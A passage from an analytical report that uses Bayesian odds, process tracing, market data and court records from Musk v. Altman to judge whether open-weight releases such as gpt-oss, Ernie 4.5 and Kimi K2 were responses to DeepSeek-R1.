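If investors were right that Zhipu AI and MiniMax had the most to lose from K3, those two companies should have reacted most strongly. Yet the quick releases that Taboga describes came from Anthropic and Google, and Alibaba promised to open its largest model within three days. This is weak evidence against the idea that the most threatened developers respond first, but large companies may have had more models ready. Alibaba's AI laboratory is also a small part of its business, so a serious threat to the laboratory might barely affect the share price.

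Björkegren's study of government bonds covers many releases instead of two. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, long-term US yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Among open releases, it made no clear difference whether the developer was Chinese. Investors may therefore think openness itself has economic consequences. But reading these movements as effects of the releases assumes that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves yields, and a policy that influenced both would break that assumption.

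Neither study measures what developers were thinking. Prices reflect investors' expectations, which may include how they think a company will respond. If investors expected Anthropic to release something better than K3 within days, as it did, that expectation would have limited the fall in its futures. The 1.8 per cent drop could mean that investors saw K3 as a minor threat, or that they saw it as a serious one but trusted Anthropic to deal with it.

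## Weighing public statements, leaks and court documents

People inside a company sometimes write down why they want to release a model, or explain it later to a reporter or a court. These accounts are the most direct evidence of a developer's reasons, but they can be selective, self-serving or wrong. An analyst has to decide how much each one should change the view formed from the earlier checks.

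### Updating the odds

The standard rule is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 25 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 3. Prior odds are the analyst's odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the analyst's odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the release was a response, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the release was not a response.

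Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a release was a response, then learns that the chief executive mentioned the rival in an interview. Perhaps 60 per cent of executives would mention the rival if the release was a response, and 30 per cent would if it wasn't, because interviewers ask about competitors. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3, and the probability rises to 40 per cent.

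These inputs are guesses, but writing them down makes the analyst consider how likely the same remark would be if the release were not a response. That likelihood can vary widely depending on whether the alternative is pre-emption, a common cause or coincidence. For example, a message urging colleagues to publish before a rival does is quite likely under pre-emption and very unlikely under coincidence. The analyst should also count each fact only once. If a short gap between two releases helped to set the prior odds, it can't also be used as new evidence.

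### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists often have to explain a single event, such as the start of a war, when there are too few similar cases for statistics. In a method called process tracing, they work out what should have happened along the way if each explanation were true, then look for evidence that it did. Two of their tests, named by Stephen Van Evera, are especially useful for model releases.

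A hoop test checks for something that must be true if the explanation is right. Failing the test nearly rules out the explanation, while passing it adds little support. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would be hard to explain any other way. Finding such evidence strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it means little, because most real causes don't leave such clear evidence.

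The table turns both tests into likelihood ratios, using invented probabilities and a starting belief of 25 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability if a response | Probability if not | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: there was time to react | 98% | 60% | 35% | 2% |
| Smoking gun: an internal message gives the rival's release as the reason | 20% | 1% | 87% | 21% |

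The lead-time check is a hoop test. OpenAI's decision to open gpt-oss passed easily, but with 197 days between R1 and gpt-oss, it would have passed whether or not R1 had any influence, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Several reports of one source

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Five independent reports, each with a ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 3^5, or 243, enough to raise a 25 per cent belief to about 99 per cent. But if all five outlets rely on the same unnamed source, the first story makes the other four likely whether or not the source is right. The combined ratio then stays close to 3, and the belief should rise only to about 50 per cent. For example, several outlets covered OpenAI's 2023 plan for an open model by repeating The Information's story.

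Two articles about court documents can also share a single source. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk accused OpenAI, which he co-founded, of abandoning the non-profit mission he had funded. Heath (2026) selected highlights from the evidence for a newsletter article, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Verge republished them as *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, so a reader who finds both has seen only one journalist's selection.

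A large collection of evidence can also depend on one person. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the OpenAI co-founder describes a memo on Sam Altman that he prepared for the company's independent directors. He said he wanted to build up a picture from many small pieces of evidence, and that most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The screenshots may record separate events, but any bias in Murati's selection would affect the whole set.

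Researchers can weigh leaks by tracing each story back to whoever first knew the fact. Confirmation from a second person adds evidence if that person knew about the plan directly. Two employees who heard about the plan at the same meeting can both confirm what somebody said there, but they don't provide two independent reasons to think it was true.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how much they usually reveal about a company's motives, from strongest to weakest. It also lists who might benefit from each answer.

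| Evidence | Who may gain by calling a release a response | Who may gain by denying it |
|---|---|---|
| Records made at the time | Staff who want money or a quick decision | Staff who want credit for an original plan |
| Sworn testimony | An opponent attacking the company's stated motives | A company defending them |
| Dated commitments | A company telling customers to wait for its answer to a rival | A company that wants to look like the leader |
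| Anonymous leaks | A source who wants the company to move faster | A source protecting the company's reputation |
| Later explanations by executives | Executives seeking government support or excusing a reversal | Executives who want to seem principled or ahead |

Records made at the time deserve the most weight because their writers didn't know how things would turn out and usually weren't writing for the public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, once asked in a private journal what would get him to a billion dollars. When lawyers questioned him about it years later, he said the mission had been his primary motivation and money a secondary one, according to Heath. That answer may be true, but he gave it knowing what the lawsuit was about.

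Witnesses under oath risk a penalty for lying, and the other side's lawyers can challenge them. But they also forget things. Sutskever thought he knew which director had asked for the memo but could not remember when, and dates are essential to a study of release timing. Witnesses may also contradict each other. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. She said she did not believe him. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes repeated testimony about whether Altman and Musk could be trusted. An oath alone isn't a good reason to accept what executives say about their own motives.

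A dated commitment, such as Moonshot's promise to publish Kimi K3's weights, is excellent evidence that a company had made a decision by that date, better than testimony. It ranks below testimony here because it seldom includes a reason. Leaks can reveal plans early, but readers usually can't tell how much the source knew or what the source wanted. Executives' later explanations come last because executives give them after seeing how the public received the release.

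Several groups benefit when people call an open release a response to China. A company lobbying for lighter rules or public money can say it needs help to keep up. American politicians can point to a threat, and Chinese officials can take credit for changing an American company's policy. A company can also use a rival as an excuse for reversing its own policy. Fortune (2025) called OpenAI's spring announcement of an open model "a pretty big about-face". Blaming competition would be less embarrassing than admitting that the old policy was a mistake, though Altman had come close to admitting that earlier in the year.

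A company that denies responding to a rival may be trying to reassure investors that it leads the industry, or to avoid advertising a competitor's product. Statements against the speaker's interests are the most convincing. If OpenAI said privately that it had to release an open model because of R1, that would be much stronger evidence than the same statement made to an official deciding whether to subsidise open models.

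### Altman's 2022 plan for an open model

The records unsealed in *Musk v. Altman* include a few private messages about open models. Press coverage can alert an analyst to such documents, but the analyst should then find the exhibits, because summaries can change their meaning. For example, The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* says that Brockman's journal called the non-profit mission "a lie". The longer passage in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) is conditional. Brockman did not want to say that he and his colleagues were committed to the non-profit, because that would be a lie if they switched to a for-profit company three months later. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* also has the conditional wording.

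The most important document for open models is an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. Willison quotes it and gives the author, recipients and date, but no exhibit number. Altman wrote that there had been extensive discussions of open-source strategy, and that he wanted to create a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was the company behind Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that had become very popular that year. Altman added that such releases helped discourage others from publishing equally powerful models and made it harder for new efforts to raise money.

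Altman's email describes a plan for pre-emption. It is also strong evidence of motive, since it's hard to see why he would have written it if competition had played no part in the plan. If 30 per cent of executives with a pre-emptive motive would put it in writing and only 1 per cent of those without one would write something similar, the likelihood ratio is 30, which would raise a 25 per cent belief in that motive to 91 per cent.

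Some caution is needed because Altman wanted the board's support, and a proposal seems more urgent when a competitor is about to move first. If 5 per cent of executives without the motive would use that argument anyway, the ratio falls to 6 and the belief rises only to 67 per cent. But Altman was writing to the board of a non-profit with a public mission, and could have mentioned only the benefits for developers. He had less to gain from adding that the release would make fundraising harder for newcomers, so that part is especially convincing.

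The other messages are texts from 2022 between Sutskever and Murati, which Heath reproduces. It is easy to misread who wrote what.

| Writer | Position |
|---|---|
| Sutskever | OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough to hurt Stability |
| Murati | OpenAI should set standards for a growing group of developers, which would help it keep its lead and reduce competition |
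| Probably Murati | Releasing "at any cost" within a couple of weeks because of Stability would not fit the writer's motivations |

The objection to rushing has no sender's name attached. It is most likely Murati's, because it follows her message as a new paragraph and its mention of the writer's motivations makes sense right after a list of her aims. But the heading above the exchange is about Sutskever's concerns, so a hurried reader could easily attribute the objection to him and conclude that he complained both that OpenAI was doing too little to hurt Stability and that it was trying too hard to beat it. The original exhibit should show who sent each message and when.

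Neither Sutskever nor Murati opposed open releases. Sutskever wanted a more serious effort against Stability, and his message doesn't mention speed. Murati also wanted to reduce competition, but in the long term and by winning over developers. If she wrote the last paragraph, she objected to a deadline that depended on a competitor.

The objector also mentions that OpenAI had heard Stability was about to open a similar model. A release can be pre-emptive only if the developer has heard such news, and someone who disliked the rush had little reason to invent it. However, the texts and the email are not fully independent, because all three people worked together and may have heard the same rumour. Heath does not identify the model or the month, so the texts may be about a different model from the one in Altman's email.

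OpenAI did not publish the small model, but two months after the email it released ChatGPT, a hosted product. Willison's *26 posts tagged “sam-altman”* quotes a February 2023 Forbes account in which OpenAI had shelved the chatbot, then reversed that decision in November after other projects failed to catch on internally and as tools like Stable Diffusion caused a boom in AI. If Forbes was right, the open release of Stable Diffusion helped prompt OpenAI to release a closed product. But this is a journalist's explanation, written after ChatGPT had become a success, and it is much weaker evidence of motive than the email.

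### Why the messages are weak evidence about 2025

The email is strong evidence of what Altman wanted in October 2022. OpenAI released gpt-oss 1,039 days later, after Sutskever and Murati had left the company. Altman named Stability as the competitor, not DeepSeek, and described a small model at the level of GPT-3, whereas gpt-oss can reason through problems step by step.

The email is evidence both for and against R1's influence. An executive who once saw an open model as a competitive weapon is more likely to see it that way again, which makes a response to R1 more plausible. But the email also shows that OpenAI had considered an open model long before R1 existed, so it might have released one eventually anyway. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance of such an email in 2022 if gpt-oss was a response to R1, and a 25 per cent chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which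 would raise a 50 per cent belief that gpt-oss was a response to only about 55 per cent.

The 2022 email helps show why a launch announcement that doesn't mention a competitor, like the one for gpt-oss, proves little. Altman privately told the board that OpenAI hoped to make fundraising harder for start-ups, which a company is unlikely to say in public.

### How litigation selects what becomes public

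A company's message can appear in a trial only if somebody wrote it and kept it, lawyers asked for it, one side decided it was useful, and the judge allowed it. A legal protection, such as the one for confidential advice, may also keep it out. Most messages about a model release will never reach a trial, especially if the lawsuit is about something else.

*Musk v. Altman* was about promises made in OpenAI's early years. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) had roughly 80 entries by 1 May, mostly about the company's founding, funding and control. Only eight date from October 2022 or later, and none of those is about open models. The list omits Altman's email to the board and the Sutskever and Murati texts, although the court had unsealed the texts in January. Anyone who relied on the list would have found no sign that OpenAI had planned an open language model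 in 2022.

Openness did come up in the trial. KTVU's *Live updates* reports in its coverage of the closing arguments that the two sides disagreed about whether open source was part of OpenAI's mission. Both sides therefore had a reason to look for documents about openness, but mainly old ones. In a 2016 email, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that OpenAI's lawyer used this reply against Musk, then asked whether xAI had opened its own advanced models. Musk answered, "No, but it will." The lawyer was trying to show that Musk had accepted secrecy, and neither side needed to explain the timing of a model release in 2025.

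Each side also looked for documents that would hurt the other. Axios' *Musk vs. Altman is about what we don't already know* (2026) argued as the trial began that the most important question was whether either side could expose damaging information, almost regardless of the verdict. Embarrassing messages were therefore much more likely to surface than dull ones. If one message in 5,000 gave a competitor as the reason for a release, lawyers searching 10,000 messages would have an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one. Altman's email is good evidence that he had this motive on one occasion, but it can't show how often competitors influenced OpenAI's decisions.

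Lawyers also choose where a quotation begins and ends. One of Musk's filings said he had insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. The call notes OpenAI published in reply show Musk asking how to move from a non-profit to something essentially philanthropic that would also be a type of company. The longer quotation changes the meaning considerably. But OpenAI is an interested party too, and its extracts from Brockman's journal omit some text, marked with an ellipsis.

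Legal rules and accidents also affect what evidence comes out in court. Musk texted Brockman about a settlement two days before the trial. According to The Next Web, the jury could not consider the exchange, but Brockman's private journal was admissible. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a lawyer instructs Sutskever not to answer a question, and the lawyers then disagree about what is confidential. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers failed to object to one document, which accidentally made it possible to introduce wide-ranging evidence about his attempt to buy OpenAI.

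The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't settle any of the questions about motives, because the jury decided the case on timing. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that two weeks of testimony had produced no conclusive document, and the judge said the case would depend on whom the jurors believed. The jury then took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

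The absence of DeepSeek from these records is therefore very weak evidence that R1 had no influence on gpt-oss. Musk first sued eleven months before R1 came out. Suppose that, if gpt-oss was a response, there was an 80 per cent chance that somebody at OpenAI wrote a message saying so, and a 5 per cent chance that this lawsuit would reveal such a message. The chance of seeing one would then be only 4 per cent, and not seeing one would lower the probability of a response from 50 per cent to 49 per cent. If a lawsuit about gpt-oss itself had a 60 per cent chance of revealing such a message, not seeing one would lower the probability from 50 per cent to 34 per cent.

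## DeepSeek-R1: what prompted it and what followed it

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and kept the weights private. DeepSeek previewed a similar model 69 days later and published R1 130 days after o1-preview. This order makes R1 look like a response to OpenAI, much as gpt-oss later looked like a response to R1.

| Date | Event | Days after o1-preview |
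|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers R1-Lite-Preview in its chatbot and promises open models | 69 |
| 25 December 2024 | Weights of V3, R1's base model, appear online | 104 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 | 130 |

### When the reasoning work began

DeepSeek's training method is older than o1-preview. R1 learned to reason through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model answers the same question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the algorithm to a paper by Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

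Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, described a similar direction in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He called maths and code natural testing grounds for general AI because a system can check its own answers there and teach itself. But they were only one of three bets he listed, and he did not mention a reasoning model.

The most detailed history of the project came later, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a revised account of R1 published in Nature. According to the supplement, the team first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves and made no real progress on AIME, an American school maths competition. It then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters and saw large gains. The supplement does not date these trials, but the 32-billion-parameter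 model seems to have been Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which came out a week after o1-preview, so that trial probably came after o1-preview too.

One sentence in the supplement leaves unclear whether DeepSeek was training models to reason before o1 came out. It describes an experiment on another Alibaba model, Qwen2-Math-7B, "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model, OpenAI-o1". Read literally, this means DeepSeek was already doing such training in August or early September 2024. But the phrase may well refer to the base model's release date, because the experiment's stated purpose was to ensure that the base model had not been trained on another model's reasoning, and only its release date matters for that. The results also include scores on the 2025 AIME, held in February 2025, so DeepSeek did some of the testing after R1 was released.

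The lead-time check doesn't help much either. R1's two main reinforcement learning runs took about 12 days, so DeepSeek could have started after seeing o1-preview and still had a preview ready in 69 days.

Other developers' releases are more revealing. Moonshot announced a maths reasoning model, k0-math, on 16 November, four days before R1-Lite-Preview, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview on 28 November. Three Chinese companies showed reasoning models within 13 days, nine to eleven weeks after o1-preview. They may have hurried because of each other, but the shared cause was clearly that OpenAI had just shown the approach worked.

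DeepSeek also measured itself against OpenAI. Its launch notice claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on two maths benchmarks and included a chart of scores rising as the model reasoned for longer (DeepSeek, 2024). The forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* noted the resemblance to OpenAI's results. By January, DeepSeek was comparing R1 with a version of o1 dated 17 December, so it was still updating its target in the five weeks before release.

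This evidence suggests that DeepSeek would very probably have trained models to reason even if OpenAI had not released o1-preview (about 90 per cent confidence). But o1-preview probably changed what DeepSeek built with its reasoning research, or how soon it showed the result (about 80 per cent).

That influence need not have involved copying. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* cites media reports that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' output. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but the company has an interest in saying so and has not published its training data. Still, The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* notes that OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1-preview's reasoning, so there was less to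 copy. V3's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, before o1-preview existed. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it collected for V3 included many answers written by OpenAI models, so some indirect learning from older models is likely.

### Whether openness needed a trigger

DeepSeek had been releasing open models since November 2023, according to the encyclopedia page *DeepSeek LLM*. In the July 2024 interview, a journalist pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had moved from open to closed models, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. Liang replied, "We will not change to closed source." He made that commitment about two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and DeepSeek kept it with V3 and then R1.

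His reasons had little to do with any particular release. Liang thought that secrecy gave only a temporary advantage, that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers enjoyed seeing others build on their work. He called open source more of a cultural practice than a commercial one. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting that make open source sound more like a business decision. Liang said there that most revenue came from business customers. ChinaTalk infers that they pay for hosted access, since DeepSeek earns nothing when customers run the weights themselves. The interview is better evidence about R1, because Liang gave it before R1 made the company famous and before he was trying to raise money.

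DeepSeek released V3's weights under its own licence, which restricted some uses, but released R1 under the much simpler MIT licence. A closed model from OpenAI is unlikely to have prompted that change, though DeepSeek may have wanted as many developers as possible to adopt R1 while it compared well with o1. There is too little evidence to do more than guess why the licence changed. The decision to publish the weights at all was almost certainly not a response to o1-preview (about 97 per cent confidence).

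### Why 20 January?

DeepSeek released R1 around noon in Beijing, according to Geopolitechs' *deepseek founder becomes a guest*. Donald Trump took office 13 hours later. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, said that "the timing of the release is political in nature", according to CSIS's *The Evening*. He argued that China badly wanted to show that American export controls were futile or counterproductive.

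That is a plausible motive for the Chinese government, but it isn't evidence that the government chose the date. Liang's remarks that day also fit poorly with that explanation. He went straight from the release to a symposium with Premier Li Qiang, where he said American chip restrictions were still a bottleneck, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Sinocism. If he had just timed the launch to make the controls look useless, he might have been expected to tell the premier they were failing. He could, however, have been candid in private while helping to send a different message in public.

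The symposium may explain the release date, since Liang may have wanted the model out before he met the premier. The only evidence for this is that the symposium came right after the release. ChinaTalk's *China AI Policy Updates* describes the symposium as part of a wider process of consultation and revision, and the guests included bankers and a champion gymnast, so nobody had arranged it around R1.

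So many events fell in the same fortnight that almost any release date would have looked meaningful. After V3's weights appeared on 25 December, DeepSeek had 22 weekdays, not counting New Year's Day, on which to release R1 before the Lunar New Year holiday began on 28 January. Suppose observers would have called the timing political for any release from 15 January, when the United States published its new export rule, to 22 January, two days after the inauguration. Six of the 22 weekdays fall in that window, so a release in it is at most 22/6, or 3.7, times as likely if the timing was political as if it was random. That would raise an initial 10 per cent belief that the timing was political to at most 29 per cent.

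DeepSeek's previous launch is evidence against political timing. Willison found V3's weights online on Christmas Day, with no model card or announcement (*deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*). A company trying to get Washington's attention would probably not launch a model that way. This and Liang's remark to the premier lower the probability that DeepSeek chose 20 January for political effect to perhaps 15 per cent.

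DeepSeek is about as likely to have been pre-empting OpenAI. On 17 January, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would release o3-mini in about two weeks, and R1 would have made less of an impression after a newer OpenAI model. DeepSeek had a weekend to react, which is enough time to bring forward the release of a finished model, but no document shows that it did so. The holiday explains a January release better than any of these, because DeepSeek had promised R1 "soon" and its staff were about to go home, though it doesn't explain why they picked that Monday.

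### Kimi k1.5, published the same day

Moonshot published its report on Kimi k1.5 on 20 January, the same day DeepSeek released R1. Both were reasoning models that their developers compared with o1, but Moonshot kept k1.5's weights private.

The two methods are very similar. Both teams relied on reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers. Neither used tree search (exploring many partial answers), a value model (estimating how well an answer is going) or a process reward model (scoring each step). DeepSeek had tried tree search and process rewards and found that neither worked well enough at scale. If Moonshot's report had come out three months after R1, many readers would have assumed that Moonshot copied these choices from DeepSeek.

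Moonshot can't have learned its methods from DeepSeek's report, because both companies had to finish training before they could publish their results. Moonshot could have studied R1-Lite-Preview, which had been online for 61 days with its reasoning visible. However, DeepSeek had not yet explained how it trained the model, and Moonshot had announced k0-math before the preview appeared. Common causes are a better explanation, since both teams had seen o1-preview and could read the same research. Their methods also differed in some ways, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast on the two models, discusses the different reinforcement learning techniques they used. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, found similarities among several Chinese models released in those weeks, including clever engineering and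 the use of reinforcement learning.

Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models show how alike two models can be when neither team has read the other's report. If a team that had copied a rival would share these features 90 per cent of the time, and a team with only the same background would share them 50 per cent of the time, the resemblance would have a likelihood ratio of just 1.8 in favour of copying. Moonshot and DeepSeek almost certainly developed their models separately (about 90 per cent confidence).

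The shared date seems about equally likely to be a coincidence or a last-minute reaction. Two independent releases before the holiday would fall on the same one of those 22 weekdays only about 5 per cent of the time, and either company could have posted a finished report within hours of hearing about the other's. But nobody chose this pair in advance, so the 5 per cent figure is weaker evidence against coincidence than it seems.

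### Baidu's reversal

Baidu, the Chinese search company, is the clearest case of a developer becoming more open after R1. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in April 2024 that open models would fall further and further behind closed ones. On 14 February 2025, 25 days after R1's release, Baidu announced that it would open its Ernie 4.5 models from 30 June, and it did so on that date.

When DeepSeek released V2 at a very low price in May 2024, Baidu, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all responded by cutting their own prices, according to the introduction to Liang's interview. V2 was an open model too, yet Baidu kept its models closed and Li went on defending that policy. So a good open competitor was not enough by itself to make Baidu open its models. R1 put more pressure on Baidu, because Chinese businesses and government bodies rushed to connect DeepSeek's models to their internal systems.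 ChinaTalk considers much of that rush a fad, but Baidu could not have known in February how long it would last.

On an earnings call a few days after the announcement, Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models could greatly help adoption. Crediting a rival can excuse a reversal, but telling shareholders that a much smaller company taught you something is unflattering, so a likelihood ratio of 3 seems reasonable.

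The timing adds more evidence. Suppose that, without R1, Baidu had an even chance of opening its models at some point in the next two years. It would then have about an 8 per cent chance of announcing this in any particular three months. If R1 did change Baidu's mind, the chance of an announcement within three months might be 90 per cent, or about 11 times as high. That raises an initial 20 per cent belief that R1 changed Baidu's mind to 73 per cent, and Li's remark raises it to 89 per cent. Baidu is an interesting example only because it changed course, so an analyst might prefer to start at 10 per cent, which gives 79 per cent after counting both the timing and the remark.

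Baidu's decision to open Ernie 4.5 was probably a response to DeepSeek (about 85 per cent confidence). Li credited the company rather than R1 specifically, so V3 may also have contributed. Alibaba's open Qwen models may have contributed too. Baidu probably would have built Ernie 4.5 anyway (about 90 per cent), since it continued an existing series. Nothing in the record connects the 30 June release date to any competitor's plans.

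### Meta and the developers that did not change

Meta reacted more dramatically, but the reaction had less effect on how open it was with its models. In late January 2025, The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek, partly to learn how it had kept its costs low. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that month that DeepSeek had made advances Meta hoped to use in its own systems.

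R1 did not cause Meta to build Llama 4 or to release its weights (about 95 per cent confidence in each case), although Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025, 75 days after R1. Zuckerberg had said in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100 chips and expected the smaller versions early in 2025. Meta had also been publishing Llama weights since 2023, and it kept its own restrictive licence instead of adopting the MIT licence that DeepSeek used.

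R1 may have changed Llama 4 itself. Llama 4 was the first Llama to use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token and that DeepSeek used in V2, V3 and R1. Meta had time to switch after January, since a training run as large as V3's would take only 12 days on 100,000 chips, even at a tenth of full efficiency. But Mistral had popularised the design among open models in 2023, and Meta launched Llama 4 without a reasoning version, although R1 stood out for its reasoning. There is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that R1 influenced Llama 4's content, but Meta could easily have settled the design before R1 came out.

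Taboga describes American companies as responding to R1 partly by releasing open-weight models, and lists several Chinese model families that also followed. Most of these developers were already publishing weights before R1, which leaves fewer that R1 might have made more open.

| Open models after R1 | What the developer did before R1 | Could R1 explain the openness? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma | Published Gemma models from February 2024 | No |
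| Nvidia's Nemotron | Published Nemotron models in 2024 | No |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | Published Qwen models from 2023 | No |
| Z.ai's GLM-4.5 | Published earlier GLM models from 2023 | No |
| MiniMax's M2 | Published MiniMax-01 days before R1 | No |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | Kept k1.5 closed | Yes |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No open language model since GPT-2 | Yes |

R1 may have affected what the first five developers built or when they released it. According to Scientific American, the AI researcher Huan Sun thinks almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way, which would be technical spillover.

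Moonshot is a better candidate. It kept k1.5's weights private on the day DeepSeek published R1's, then released K2's weights in July. It had watched DeepSeek win worldwide attention with a model of similar ability, so R1 probably contributed to the change (about 70 per cent confidence). But K2 came almost six months later, after Baidu's announcement and many other open releases, and by then Moonshot might have been following the whole Chinese industry.

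Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35 days after R1, through its own products and cloud partners, and never published the weights. R1 had no visible effect on Anthropic's openness (about 98 per cent confidence). Anthropic had less reason to change than Baidu because it doesn't sell its models in China, where DeepSeek was winning over Baidu's potential customers.

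## gpt-oss: how far it was a response to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI had not published an open language model for more than five years when DeepSeek released R1. Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking about releasing one. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice and released it 197 days after R1.

| Date in 2025 | Days after R1 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 11 | Altman says OpenAI has been on the "wrong side of history" |
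| 17 February | 28 | Altman polls X users on what kind of model to open |
| 31 March | 70 | OpenAI announces an open-weight reasoning model |
| 10 June | 141 | Altman postpones it from June to later in the summer |
| 11 July | 172 | Altman postpones it again, for safety tests; Moonshot releases Kimi K2 |
| 23 July | 184 | US AI Action Plan supports open models |
| 2 August | 194 | EU duties on general-purpose models begin |
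| 5 August | 197 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss |
| 7 August | 199 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, a closed model |

Altman made the first remark in a Reddit question-and-answer session on the day OpenAI released o3-mini. Willison quotes Altman's full answer to a question about releasing model weights. Altman said OpenAI was discussing the idea, and that he personally thought the company had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. Later articles often leave out both caveats, which makes his opinion on an unsettled question sound like a company decision.

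Altman did not mention DeepSeek in that answer. When another user asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans for future models, Altman called R1 a very good model and said OpenAI would produce better ones but would "maintain less of a lead" than in previous years, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). That reply was about quality, not openness. VentureBeat's *OpenAI to release open source model as AI economics force strategic shift* says that R1 prompted the "wrong side of history" remark. That is probably right, given how much attention R1 was getting that week, but it is VentureBeat's inference. VentureBeat also misdates the remark to February, and Gordon misdates it to March. The March date would make the remark look like part of the announcement, which came two months after it.

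In the February poll, Altman asked whether OpenAI's next open-source project should be a model at o3-mini's level, which would still need a GPU, or the best model it could make for a phone. The o3-mini option won narrowly. OpenAI announced the model on 31 March while still developing it, and asked developers to fill in a form about the features they wanted, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025) reported.

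### Whether R1 led OpenAI to build the model

OpenAI had time to build gpt-oss from scratch after R1 came out, so the lead-time check doesn't show whether it was a response. OpenAI could also have released an open-weight model sooner by doing some extra safety testing on o3-mini, which was finished by 17 January, and publishing its weights.

OpenAI had commercial reasons not to. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) notes that the company could not release an open model that competed with its own paid ones. Before the release, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis posted his view that OpenAI had also deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known components to avoid revealing how its best models work (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

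OpenAI had probably decided to release the gpt-oss weights by the time it began post-training, and it may have decided before it chose the models' sizes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company post-trained the models with most of the weights stored at 4.25 bits each, about a quarter of the usual size. That lets the larger model fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller one run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Smaller weights also save memory on OpenAI's own servers, but fitting a model onto a laptop matters mainly if other people are going to run it.

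If OpenAI built gpt-oss to have an open-weight model to release, then whatever persuaded it to release one also caused it to build gpt-oss.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that OpenAI started work on the model after R1. In the February poll, Altman was still offering a choice between two quite different sizes, and in April TechCrunch's sources described the model as in its very early stages. The poll isn't conclusive, since a company can ask for opinions about a choice it has already made. OpenAI also said in March that it would show developers early prototypes, beginning within weeks, but this is only weak evidence of a start before R1 because it could have made a prototype from an older model in that time.

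gpt-oss has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, seven months before R1. But o3-mini's cutoff was even older when that model came out, so this doesn't show that OpenAI trained gpt-oss before R1.

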